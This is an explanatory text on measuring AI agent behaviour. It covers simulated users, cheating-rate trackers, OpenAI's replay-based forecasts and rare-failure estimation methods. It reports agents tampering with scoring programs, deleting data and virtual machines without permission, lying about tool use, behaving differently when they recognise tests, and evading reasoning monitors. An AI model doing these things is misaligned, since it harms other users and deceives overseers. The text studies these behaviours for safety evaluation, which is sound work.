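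Differences in behaviour between simulated and real customers can make the estimated success rate too high or too low. A simulated customer that gives every order number without being asked and answers every question in full makes the agent's work easier than a distracted person would, so the estimate is too high. If the simulated customer approves the wrong lamp when most people would have looked at it first, the estimate is too low. The two errors may cancel in the average while the estimates for individual tasks remain badly wrong. A developer who used those estimates to decide what to fix would work on the wrong problems.

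Comparing simulated users with people precisely requires many conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers run each of the 165 shop and airline tasks once with a person and once with a model playing the customer. The agent succeeds only with the model in 25 tasks and only with the person in 12. The simulation's success rate is then 8 percentage points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 15 points. Some of the 37 disagreements would have occurred even if the same person had held both conversations, because the agent's success depends partly on chance. Testers could subtract the 8 points from later simulated results, as Badithela and colleagues did for robot arms, but the corrected score would include the uncertainty of the correction. A new agent might also need a different correction, since an agent that asks clearer questions could narrow the gap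 between people and models.

Other tests deliberately vary the simulated customer. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) changes the customer's emotions and how the customer expresses them, while keeping the task and the database fixed. It also describes a method, Tracer, in which an agent that relies on the customer unnecessarily can make the customer dissatisfied enough to end the conversation. Earlier work varied traits such as impatience and confusion, or based the simulated customers on real conversations.

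These experiments can show that an agent does worse with an angry customer than with a calm one. To calculate an overall success rate, testers also need to know the share of customers who are angry. Without it, they have the same problem as someone whose model contains choices with no known probabilities. They can still report the success rate for each kind of customer, including the lowest, once they have checked the lowest rate with new runs to avoid the winner's curse.

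*τ-Voice*, the spoken version of the benchmark, suggests how much the environment model can matter. It uses 278 tasks and a simulated caller. With clear audio and no interruptions, the voice agents completed between 31 and 51 percent of the tasks. When Sierra added accents, street noise, a bad connection and callers who interrupt, the range fell to between 26 and 38 percent. The agents often misheard a name or an email address, so they couldn't confirm who the caller was or continue with the task. A company whose customers mostly call from quiet offices should expect results closer to the first range, and one whose customers call from the street should expect results closer to the second.

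### Reading a cheating rate

Testers can also count how often an agent misbehaves. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rates for 20 models range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing boundaries. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

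The tracker's cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal writes that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of scenarios, but that can't be right, because 62.8 percent of 25 is 15.7, which isn't a whole number. An average of 0.8 percent can come from an agent that cheats in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, or from one that cheats rarely in all of them. A company whose work resembles that one scenario would want to know which.

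The precision of these rates also depends on the number of runs. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If each of the 25 scenarios had only one variant, there would be 125 runs per model, and every rate would be a multiple of 0.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate of 1.1 percent isn't, so some scenarios must have more than one variant, unless Gray Swan left out some runs. Readers would need the number of scenarios as well as the total number of runs to judge precision, because runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results. The 25 scenarios also share 11 environments. If an agent behaves similarly throughout an environment, there are effectively fewer than 25 independent observations.

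Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1 percent, which is about as wide as an interval from 140 independent runs. Intervals this wide leave the order of the best models uncertain, but they can't explain the gap between 4.1 and 62.8 percent. Since the models faced the same scenarios, the best way to compare two of them is to take the difference between their rates in each scenario and calculate the standard error of those 25 differences. This removes the uncertainty from some scenarios being more tempting than others for every model.

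Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios and keep them private so that developers can't train on them. This secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge what the scenarios represent. If the 25 were a random sample from a larger set of situations, a model that never cheated in any of them could still cheat in up to 11 percent of that set, at 95 percent confidence. Because the researchers wrote the scenarios rather than sampling them, even that conclusion requires an argument that the 25 resemble the larger set.

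A rate also depends on what the testers count as cheating and how much of it they notice. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. A model that detects that it is being tested may also cheat less than it would in real use.

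Even a perfectly measured rate wouldn't be the share of everyday tasks in which an agent cheats. If one in 200 of a company's tasks offered an opening like those in the scenarios, and the agent never cheated otherwise, a rate of 62.8 percent would mean cheating in about one task in 320, and a rate of 0.8 percent would mean one in 25,000. If every task offered such an opening, the tracker's rates would apply directly. The company would have to examine its own tasks to find out how many do.

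## OpenAI's forecasts of model behaviour checked after release

A developer can estimate how often a model will misbehave in everyday use by testing it on real requests instead of invented scenarios. OpenAI does this with a method called Deployment Simulation, announced in June 2026. Before releasing a model, OpenAI replays past ChatGPT conversations and has the new model write the last reply. It uses the share of replies that break a rule as its forecast. After the release, it measures the same share in real traffic and compares the two.

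### Replaying a conversation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
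4. A grader, which is a language model with fixed instructions, checks each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies.

Suppose a user asked ChatGPT to compare two phone contracts and then asked which was cheaper over two years. The old model's comparison stays in the conversation, and the new model answers the second question. If the new model falsely claims to have looked up the prices, the grader should flag the reply.

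Each new reply is a run with a single step. Common requests appear in the sample as often as in real use, so the share of new replies that are flagged estimates the probability of such a reply in real use. The method needs no simulated user because real people wrote the messages, but it can't show how those people would have reacted to the new reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

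OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. It used only conversations from people who had allowed their data to be used to improve its models, after software had removed identifying information. It excluded business accounts, its own staff, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses.

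The list has 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, help with violent crime, or encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot emotionally. The other nine concern the model's own conduct, such as lying about tools, inventing facts, or claiming to work on something in the background. One of the nine is calculator hacking, in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

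### Why the error is a ratio

The rates of these behaviours in GPT-5.4's real traffic ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so a forecast of zero for every behaviour would have been wrong by at most a third of a percentage point. Absolute error also hides how large a mistake is relative to the true number. Forecasting 5 cases when there are 50 and forecasting 255 when there are 300 are both errors of 45, but the first forecast is too low by a factor of ten.

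Williams and colleagues therefore divide the larger of the two rates by the smaller:

error = max(forecast / real rate, real rate / forecast)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the public announcement of the method, reports that the median error over all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have this error, while a perfect forecast has an error of 1. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger than the median.

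Ratios aren't usable when a rate is zero, so Williams and colleagues add half a case to every count. With K flags in N replies, the rate becomes (K + ½)/(N + 1). For 200,000 replies, going from no flags to one triples the rate from 0.25 to 0.75 per 100,000, which makes the ratios for the rarest behaviours very noisy.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies has a 37 percent chance of containing no failures.

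The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
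| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The forecast for lying about tools was a success, since the rate more than tripled and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. The forecast for calculator hacking was a serious failure. It implied about three cases in 200,000 replies, while the real rate implied about 70, a difference too large to be due to chance. The forecast for inventing facts had a much larger absolute error than the one for calculator hacking, but it was off by a factor of only 2.5.

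### Comparison with simpler forecasts

The simplest forecast for GPT-5.4 is that its rates will be the same as GPT-5.2's. Based on the published rates, this forecast would also have had a median error of about 1.5, and its worst error would have been about 5 instead of 21.

Williams and colleagues had registered a hypothesis that the simulation would do better than this. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of cases. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the test did not support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). Common behaviours affect this score most, and without the forecast for one of them, inventing facts, the simulation would have had the better average. The test therefore does not settle which method is better.

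Williams and colleagues emphasise the categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of those 11 categories, but in only 3 of the other 9. This comparison is less impressive than it looks because it groups the categories by the old rate's error, which is a factor of at least 1.5 throughout the first group and smaller throughout the second. Before a release, nobody knows which group a category will belong to. However, developers mainly want a warning when something is about to get worse, and forecasting with the old rate can never provide one.

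A stronger baseline is Challenging Prompts, the test OpenAI already used for launch decisions. It uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and covers nine kinds of harmful content. Across three releases, this gives 27 changes to predict, 13 of them by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 cases (92 percent), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 percent). When Williams and colleagues also included the model's own conduct, the simulation's accuracy was 84 percent. Over all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

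With only thirteen cases, the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval for the simulation's accuracy would run from 64 to 99.8 percent if the cases were independent. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model gave a bad answer to any prompt, so the test could only show a tie, which counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 out of 10. The ties do show a weakness of fixed test sets, though. Once every model passes, the test can't detect that one is getting worse, and in real traffic GPT-5.4's rate of extremist content was about five times that of GPT-5.2.

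Williams and colleagues converted the Challenging Prompts scores into rates by fitting a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. Three points determine a line only loosely, so this was a fairly weak baseline. The simulation's forecasts were better than the baseline's in 6 of the 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues had found and corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the results, and they write that this comparison shouldn't be described as confirmatory.

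Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, but those did not beat either baseline by a statistically significant margin. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered the forecasts shown in the table in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The team therefore could not have adjusted these forecasts to fit the results, but they came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release the model. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

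### Finding misbehaviour nobody had listed

A forecast requires a list of behaviours to count, and a new model may do something that isn't on the list. Calculator hacking, for example, was new in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues ran their audit on a simulated release of that model and found that the audit would have exposed the behaviour before the actual release. The old conversations contained no examples of calculator hacking, so the new model must have produced it in response to ordinary requests.

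For GPT-5.4, OpenAI predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, and the audit of real traffic found none. This threshold is higher than the general floor because the researchers required at least ten cases in 700,000 replies and allowed for up to ten new kinds. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would occur 20 times on average in that many replies, with only a small chance of occurring fewer than ten times. But the calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs ten times or more, and the evidence for this comes from one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

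### What the replay takes for granted

Deployment Simulation assumes that future users will resemble past ones. It also assumes that an old model's replies are an acceptable start to a conversation with a new model. In the phone example, the new model might have asked about data use first, which would have changed the rest of the conversation. Finally, it assumes that the new model won't change what people ask. If the new model could book flights and earlier ones couldn't, users would ask it to book flights, and no past conversation would contain those requests.

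Williams and colleagues measured how much error these assumptions caused. They had GPT-5.4 write replies to GPT-5.2's conversations and to its own, using the same software, so any difference between the two simulated rates beyond chance had to come from the conversations. They also compared GPT-5.4's simulated rates on its own conversations with its real rates. Both sets of rates came from the same kind of conversation, so a difference had to come from the simulator.

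The simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the simulator erred mainly because they generated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users, which they have since corrected. This is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the result covers only one upgrade between similar models, and Williams and colleagues warn against applying it to a model with very different abilities.

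A forecast also depends on which weeks the sampled conversations come from. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. Changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period and now think the most recent conversations might have been better.

If a simulator is wrong by the same factor every time, comparing two simulations cancels the error. OpenAI later used this approach in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model. It compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5 and predicted, for example, that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies. The approach works only if the factor is constant, and it can change. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the simulated harassment rate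 fell slightly, from 37.6 to 36.5 per 100,000, but the real rate rose from 56.0 to 63.4.

OpenAI tested each predicted change at the 10 percent significance level without correcting for the number of tests. If there were ten categories and none had really changed, an average of one would still look significant by chance.

The same report was also supposed to compare the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the real rates, but OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that the comparison would no longer have been fair. OpenAI promised to make such comparisons a priority in future reports. A developer that wants to check its forecasts has to keep the old measuring procedure until the results are in, even after building a better one.

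### Public conversations instead of private ones

Because outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Three newer models each wrote a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

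The average error was 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. WildChat is useful to an auditor with no other data, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two models.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample contained at most two user messages, and in 3 percent the user only said hello.

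The forecasts were much worse for six categories that mostly involve tools or longer tasks, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll give errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other categories. They also give an average error of 3.6 for all eight conduct categories, which include these six. The two figures can't come from the same calculation, because an error is never below 1, so errors that large in six of the eight categories would put the average far above 3.6. They may have left out the smoothing when calculating the larger figure, in which case a few very small counts could produce very large ratios. The finding that the forecasts were worse for these six categories is more trustworthy than the figure of 37.

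Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either, but a grader may need it to tell a lie from a mistake. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the conduct categories from 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

### Coding agents with imitated tools

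Unlike a chatbot, which only replies with text, a coding agent reads files, runs programs and sends network requests, often hundreds of times in one task. To replay such a task exactly, OpenAI would have to restore every file and service to its earlier state. Running an unreleased model on the live systems instead could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the agent's tools. When the agent runs a command, the simulator writes the response that the real system would probably have given. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, when it ran on GPT-5.4. The new model was GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

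The simulator needed a lot of context to be convincing:

- The original record of the task. If the new agent runs the same command as the old one, it gets the same response, including any temporary failure of a service. Such failures matter because they often lead agents to misbehave.
- The code as it was at the time, in an isolated copy. The simulator can run many commands there and return the true result.
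- A database of past commands and responses from other tasks.
- Read-only access to network services, which lets the simulator look things up without changing them.

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the beginning of a task and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time without the extra context and 49.5 percent of the time with all of it, close to the 50 percent expected if the two were indistinguishable.

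A judge guessing at random would also score 50 percent, so the test is only as good as its judge. Williams and colleagues tried to improve the judge's instructions along with the simulator's. But when OpenAI repeated the test for its next model with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the judge picked the simulated version as the real one only 42 percent of the time. The agents and tasks had also changed, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the newer judge was better at spotting simulations.

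In a more relevant check, GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, and its rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. This doesn't fully test the case that matters, in which a new model takes a different path, so the simulator can rely less on the original record and has to invent more. The sample also included only tasks for which OpenAI still had the complete code.

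The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would seriously misbehave more often than GPT-5.5, for example by deleting data without permission or getting around security controls. OpenAI reports that it saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use by its staff. In one real case, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it wiped three others instead.

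### When most of the flags are false

All these rates measure how often graders flag messages, and graders make mistakes. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 messages, and the grader flags every case but also flags 0.1 percent of the other messages. In a million messages, it correctly flags 100 and wrongly flags about 1,000. About 91 percent of the flags are then false, even though the grader classifies about 99.9 percent of messages correctly.

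The measured rate in this example is 11 per 10,000, while the true rate is 1. If the behaviour became twice as common, the measured rate would rise only to 12, and a forecast of 11 would be off by a factor of only 1.09. Checking the forecast with the same grader before and after release can't reveal that the behaviour doubled, because both numbers include the same false alarms.

If we know the grader's error rates, we can correct the measured rate:

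p = (m − f) / (s − f)

Here p is the true rate, m is the measured rate, s is the share of real cases that the grader catches, and f is the share of innocent messages that it flags. In the example, p correctly comes out as 1 in 10,000, but this requires knowing f very precisely. If f could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.11 percent, p could be between zero and 2 in 10,000.

OpenAI's graders must raise false alarms much less often than the one in the example, at least for the rare categories. They flagged the rarest behaviour in GPT-5.4's real traffic in 2.2 of every 100,000 replies, so false alarms made up at most 0.0022 percent of replies. Most of those flags could still be false. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already validated, and say they may be imperfect. In its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours, and that the grader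 for invented facts is known to produce more false alarms than others.

Missed cases distort a comparison between two models less than they distort each model's rate, provided the grader misses the same share for both. If it misses half the cases with both the old and new models, each measured rate is half the true rate, but the ratio between them is correct. This condition would not hold if the new model were better at hiding its misbehaviour.

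### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Replayed conversations should be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones, because real people wrote them. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by having a separate copy of the model classify each transcript as a test or real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in a safety test and for metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the task's scenario, such as considering how a grader will score an answer.

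| Measure | Real traffic | Simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9 to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions a safety test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2 to 26.8% (safety tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84 to 76% |

The classifier often relied on obvious clues, such as questions written like an exam. Its mistakes on real traffic mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The simulation used GPT-5.2's own past conversations, so the table doesn't show whether a model notices that someone else wrote its earlier replies. It also covers only chat, and an agent might notice an imitated tool more easily than a replayed conversation.

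The effect of recognising a test depends on the model. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and stating the true purpose had the opposite effect to stating a false one. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may fail because it solves the wrong problem.

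*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reacted differently. On a task designed to tempt it to cheat, the model cheated 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, which cheated 57 percent of the time without it and 53 percent with it. The line also hints at what the test measures, which may partly explain why the result differs from Hsu and Arnesen's. peralice calls the findings very tentative, but a drop that large would make a forecast of cheating based on an ordinary test nearly five times too low.

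The problem has grown since OpenAI announced its method. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) and concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, future Astra models will always recognise when they are in a test. The findings don't support so strong a conclusion, because replayed conversations contain far fewer clues than the usual tests.

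A model's ability to evade the monitors may be the bigger threat to these forecasts, because the graders for misaligned conduct read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Much of the improvement may be real, since OpenAI's other tests also found the model better behaved. But if some of the drop in flags came from misbehaviour that the grader could no longer detect, the grader will miss it in real traffic too, and the forecast will still look accurate.

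## Estimating failures too rare to appear in ordinary samples

OpenAI's replayed conversations can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, but rarer failures still matter for a popular chatbot. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

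Counting failures is a poor way to estimate such a probability. If p is the true failure probability and n is the number of runs, the standard error divided by p is

relative error = √((1 − p)/(pn)) ≈ 1/√(pn)

If each run fails with probability p, the expected number of failures in n runs is pn. Estimating p with a relative error of 10 percent takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. That means about 100 million runs if p is one in a million, and 100 billion if p is one in a billion.

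### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling runs an altered system in which failures are common and then corrects for the alteration. Let p(y) be the probability of run y in the original system, q(y) its probability in the altered one, and F(y) equal 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. Then

P(failure) = Σ p(y)F(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × F(y)

The last expression is an average over runs of the altered system, where each failure counts as its importance weight, p(y)/q(y), instead of 1. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered system can produce every failing run that the original can.

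Suppose an agent fails only if it makes five independent errors, each with probability 0.01. The failure probability is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, and estimating it to within 10 percent by counting failures would take about a trillion runs. If we raise the probability of each error to 0.5, one run in 32 fails on average. We then weight each failure by the ratio of its original probability to its raised probability, which is (0.01/0.5)⁵, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying this weight by 1/32 gives 10⁻¹⁰, the original failure probability. With n runs, the relative error is √(31/n), so about 3,100 runs reduce it to 10 percent.

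Suppose the agent can also fail through a single, quite different action with probability 10⁻⁸, and the altered system never takes that action. The true failure probability is now about 10⁻⁸, but the estimate is still about 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times too low. The error bar is still plus or minus 10 percent, because it depends only on the failures in the sample, and they all have the same weight.

The estimate is hardly more reliable if the altered system takes the second route once in a million runs, a hundred times as often as the original does. The method is right on average, but there is a 99.7 percent chance that none of the 3,100 samples takes that route. If one does, its weight of 0.01 makes the estimate about 320 times too high. Reducing the relative error to 10 percent would actually take about 98 million samples.

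Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error:

(relative error)² = (1 − r + D)/(rn)

Here r is the share of altered runs that fail. D measures how unevenly the alteration raises the probabilities of the different ways of failing, and is zero if the alteration multiplies them all by the same factor. In the example with one route, r is 1/32 and D is 0. Adding the neglected second route leaves r almost unchanged but raises D to about 30,000. A tester can easily measure r, but if the sample misses a route, the tester will also underestimate D.

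### An altered language model as the sampler

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of a whole reply. Yang and colleagues therefore used an adjusted copy of the model as the altered system. Both the original and the copy can calculate the probability of any reply, so the importance weights are exact.

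The tests covered 319 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events were harmless, such as a particular word appearing in the next 50 tokens. For GPT-2 Small and words with a probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 samples to put 95 percent of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth, while counting would have needed about 92 million. Preparing each altered model took another 38,400 runs and some training, but even including this preparation, counting would have taken about 950 times as much computing time.

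For more common events, the preparation isn't worth it. The table shows results for three given words appearing in a given order within ten tokens, again for an accuracy of a factor of ten in 95 percent of estimates:

| Probability of the event | Runs needed by counting | Samples needed after training | Saving in total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times (a loss) |
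| 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 times (a loss) |
| 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times |
| 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

The reduction was smaller, at most 11-fold, when the three words could appear in any order. The event can then happen in more ways, and the altered model has to cover them all.

Training also needs a signal that shows which changes make the event more likely. When the event is writing a known word, the model's probability of writing that word works well. There is no such obvious signal for "the agent deleted important data", and if the chosen signal fits only some ways of deleting data, the altered model may rarely produce the others. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights in a sample cannot be used to prove that it covers every way of failing.

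### Failures that took another form

A study of code-writing models ran into a problem very similar to the missed second route. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied versions of Qwen3-8B given extra training to write secure code. In one task, the model has to write code that compares two secret values without revealing anything about them through how long the comparison takes. Two thousand attempts typically contained no failures, so nobody could tell from them whether the extra training had made failures rarer.

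Reichherzer and colleagues altered models to reverse the effect of the extra training, so that failures became common. They checked 1,024 samples from one such model and used them to estimate the unaltered model's failure rate in two ways. The first reweights the failures, as in ordinary importance sampling. The second, extrapolation, measures how fast the failure rate changes with the strength of the alteration and follows that trend back to the unaltered model. It assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with that strength.

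Of 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. For 12 of the 41, the model had to write whole functions, which could be insecure in several ways. The table shows six of these, with each estimate as a multiple of the directly counted rate. The last column is the share of the directly observed failures whose exact program also appeared among the failures of the altered model:

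| Counted rate | Extrapolation | Reweighting (95% interval) | Failures also seen in the altered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.31 | 0.013 (0.008 to 0.02) | 0% |
| 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.86 | 11 (0.19 to 52) | 0% |
| 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 | 0.041 (0.021 to 0.091) | 12% |
| 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 5.03 | 1.32 (0.85 to 2.11) | 90% |
| 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.88 | 1.08 (0.58 to 1.91) | 97% |
| 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.52 | 1.05 (0.81 to 1.37) | 100% |

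In the first row, reweighting gave a rate about 77 times too low, and even the upper end of its interval was 50 times too low. The second row shows the opposite problem, where a single rare failure with a large weight can dominate the estimate. Reweighting was more accurate than extrapolation when the altered model produced nearly all the known forms of failure.

Extrapolation also produced large errors, with one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high. Comparing the two estimates is still useful because they depend on different assumptions. In the first row they differ by a factor of 100, which is a good reason to doubt them. Agreement is less informative, since in the third row they differ by only a factor of three and both are far too low.

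Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, had already used extrapolation, fitting a line to failure rates at several strengths of alteration. They report that it clearly outperformed importance sampling on realistic prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. But in the study by Reichherzer and colleagues, importance sampling was more accurate for short pieces of code that could fail in only one way. Neither method is always better, and an auditor doesn't know beforehand how many ways a failure can happen.

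### Giving more samples to promising runs

Splitting copies partial runs that look closer to failure, without changing the system. Suppose a tester starts 1,000 replies, each weighted 1/1,000, and pauses them after a few words. Ten look dangerous, and their combined weight is 0.01. The tester replaces them with 500 copies, each weighted 0.01/500, and keeps 500 of the harmless ones, each weighted 0.99/500. If five of the dangerous copies fail and none of the harmless replies do, the estimate is 5 × 0.01/500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling with 1,000 replies would probably have found no failures.

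For the five-step failure, splitting after each wrong step would take about 49,500 partial runs per stage to reach a relative error of 10 percent. That is far more than the 3,100 samples importance sampling needs, but far fewer than a trillion. But splitting wouldn't find the second route, because a single sudden action leaves no partial progress to copy.

Liu and colleagues applied weighted ensemble sampling, a form of splitting long used to simulate molecules, to language models. At regular checkpoints, their program sorts unfinished replies into groups and gives each group about the same number of copies. Early in a reply, it groups them by the model's internal activity, which can hint at what the model will write. Later, it groups them by a score for how harmful the text is so far. The estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups, but poor grouping makes it vary more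 from run to run.

The first test used a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The goal was to estimate how often one prompt led to a toxic story, and the reference rate was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. With 14,336 samples per estimate, the best version of the method needed about half as many samples as counting to reach the same accuracy. Grouping by the harm score alone was worse than counting, and random grouping gave an estimate of zero about 91 percent of the time.

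Halving the number of samples is a modest gain for an event this rare. The best version's estimates still had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the event's rate, so a single estimate would show little more than that the event is rare.

Liu and colleagues also tried prompts from StrongREJECT on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 1,024 samples per estimate. These failures were much more common. For a disinformation prompt with a reference rate of 2.6 percent, the estimates from Llama had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, about the same as the standard error of 0.50 from counting failures in the same number of samples. The method helped most clearly on a prompt about illegal goods with a rate of 0.25 percent, where its estimates varied less than half as much as counting would. These comparisons are rough because each prompt had only five repetitions.

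Weighted ensemble samples also remain useful if the definition of failure changes. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made failures more than six times as common. The best weighted ensemble estimate was about 1 percent below the new reference rate. Two importance samplers designed for the old definition gave rates about 60 percent too low because they had rarely produced the milder stories that now counted as failures.

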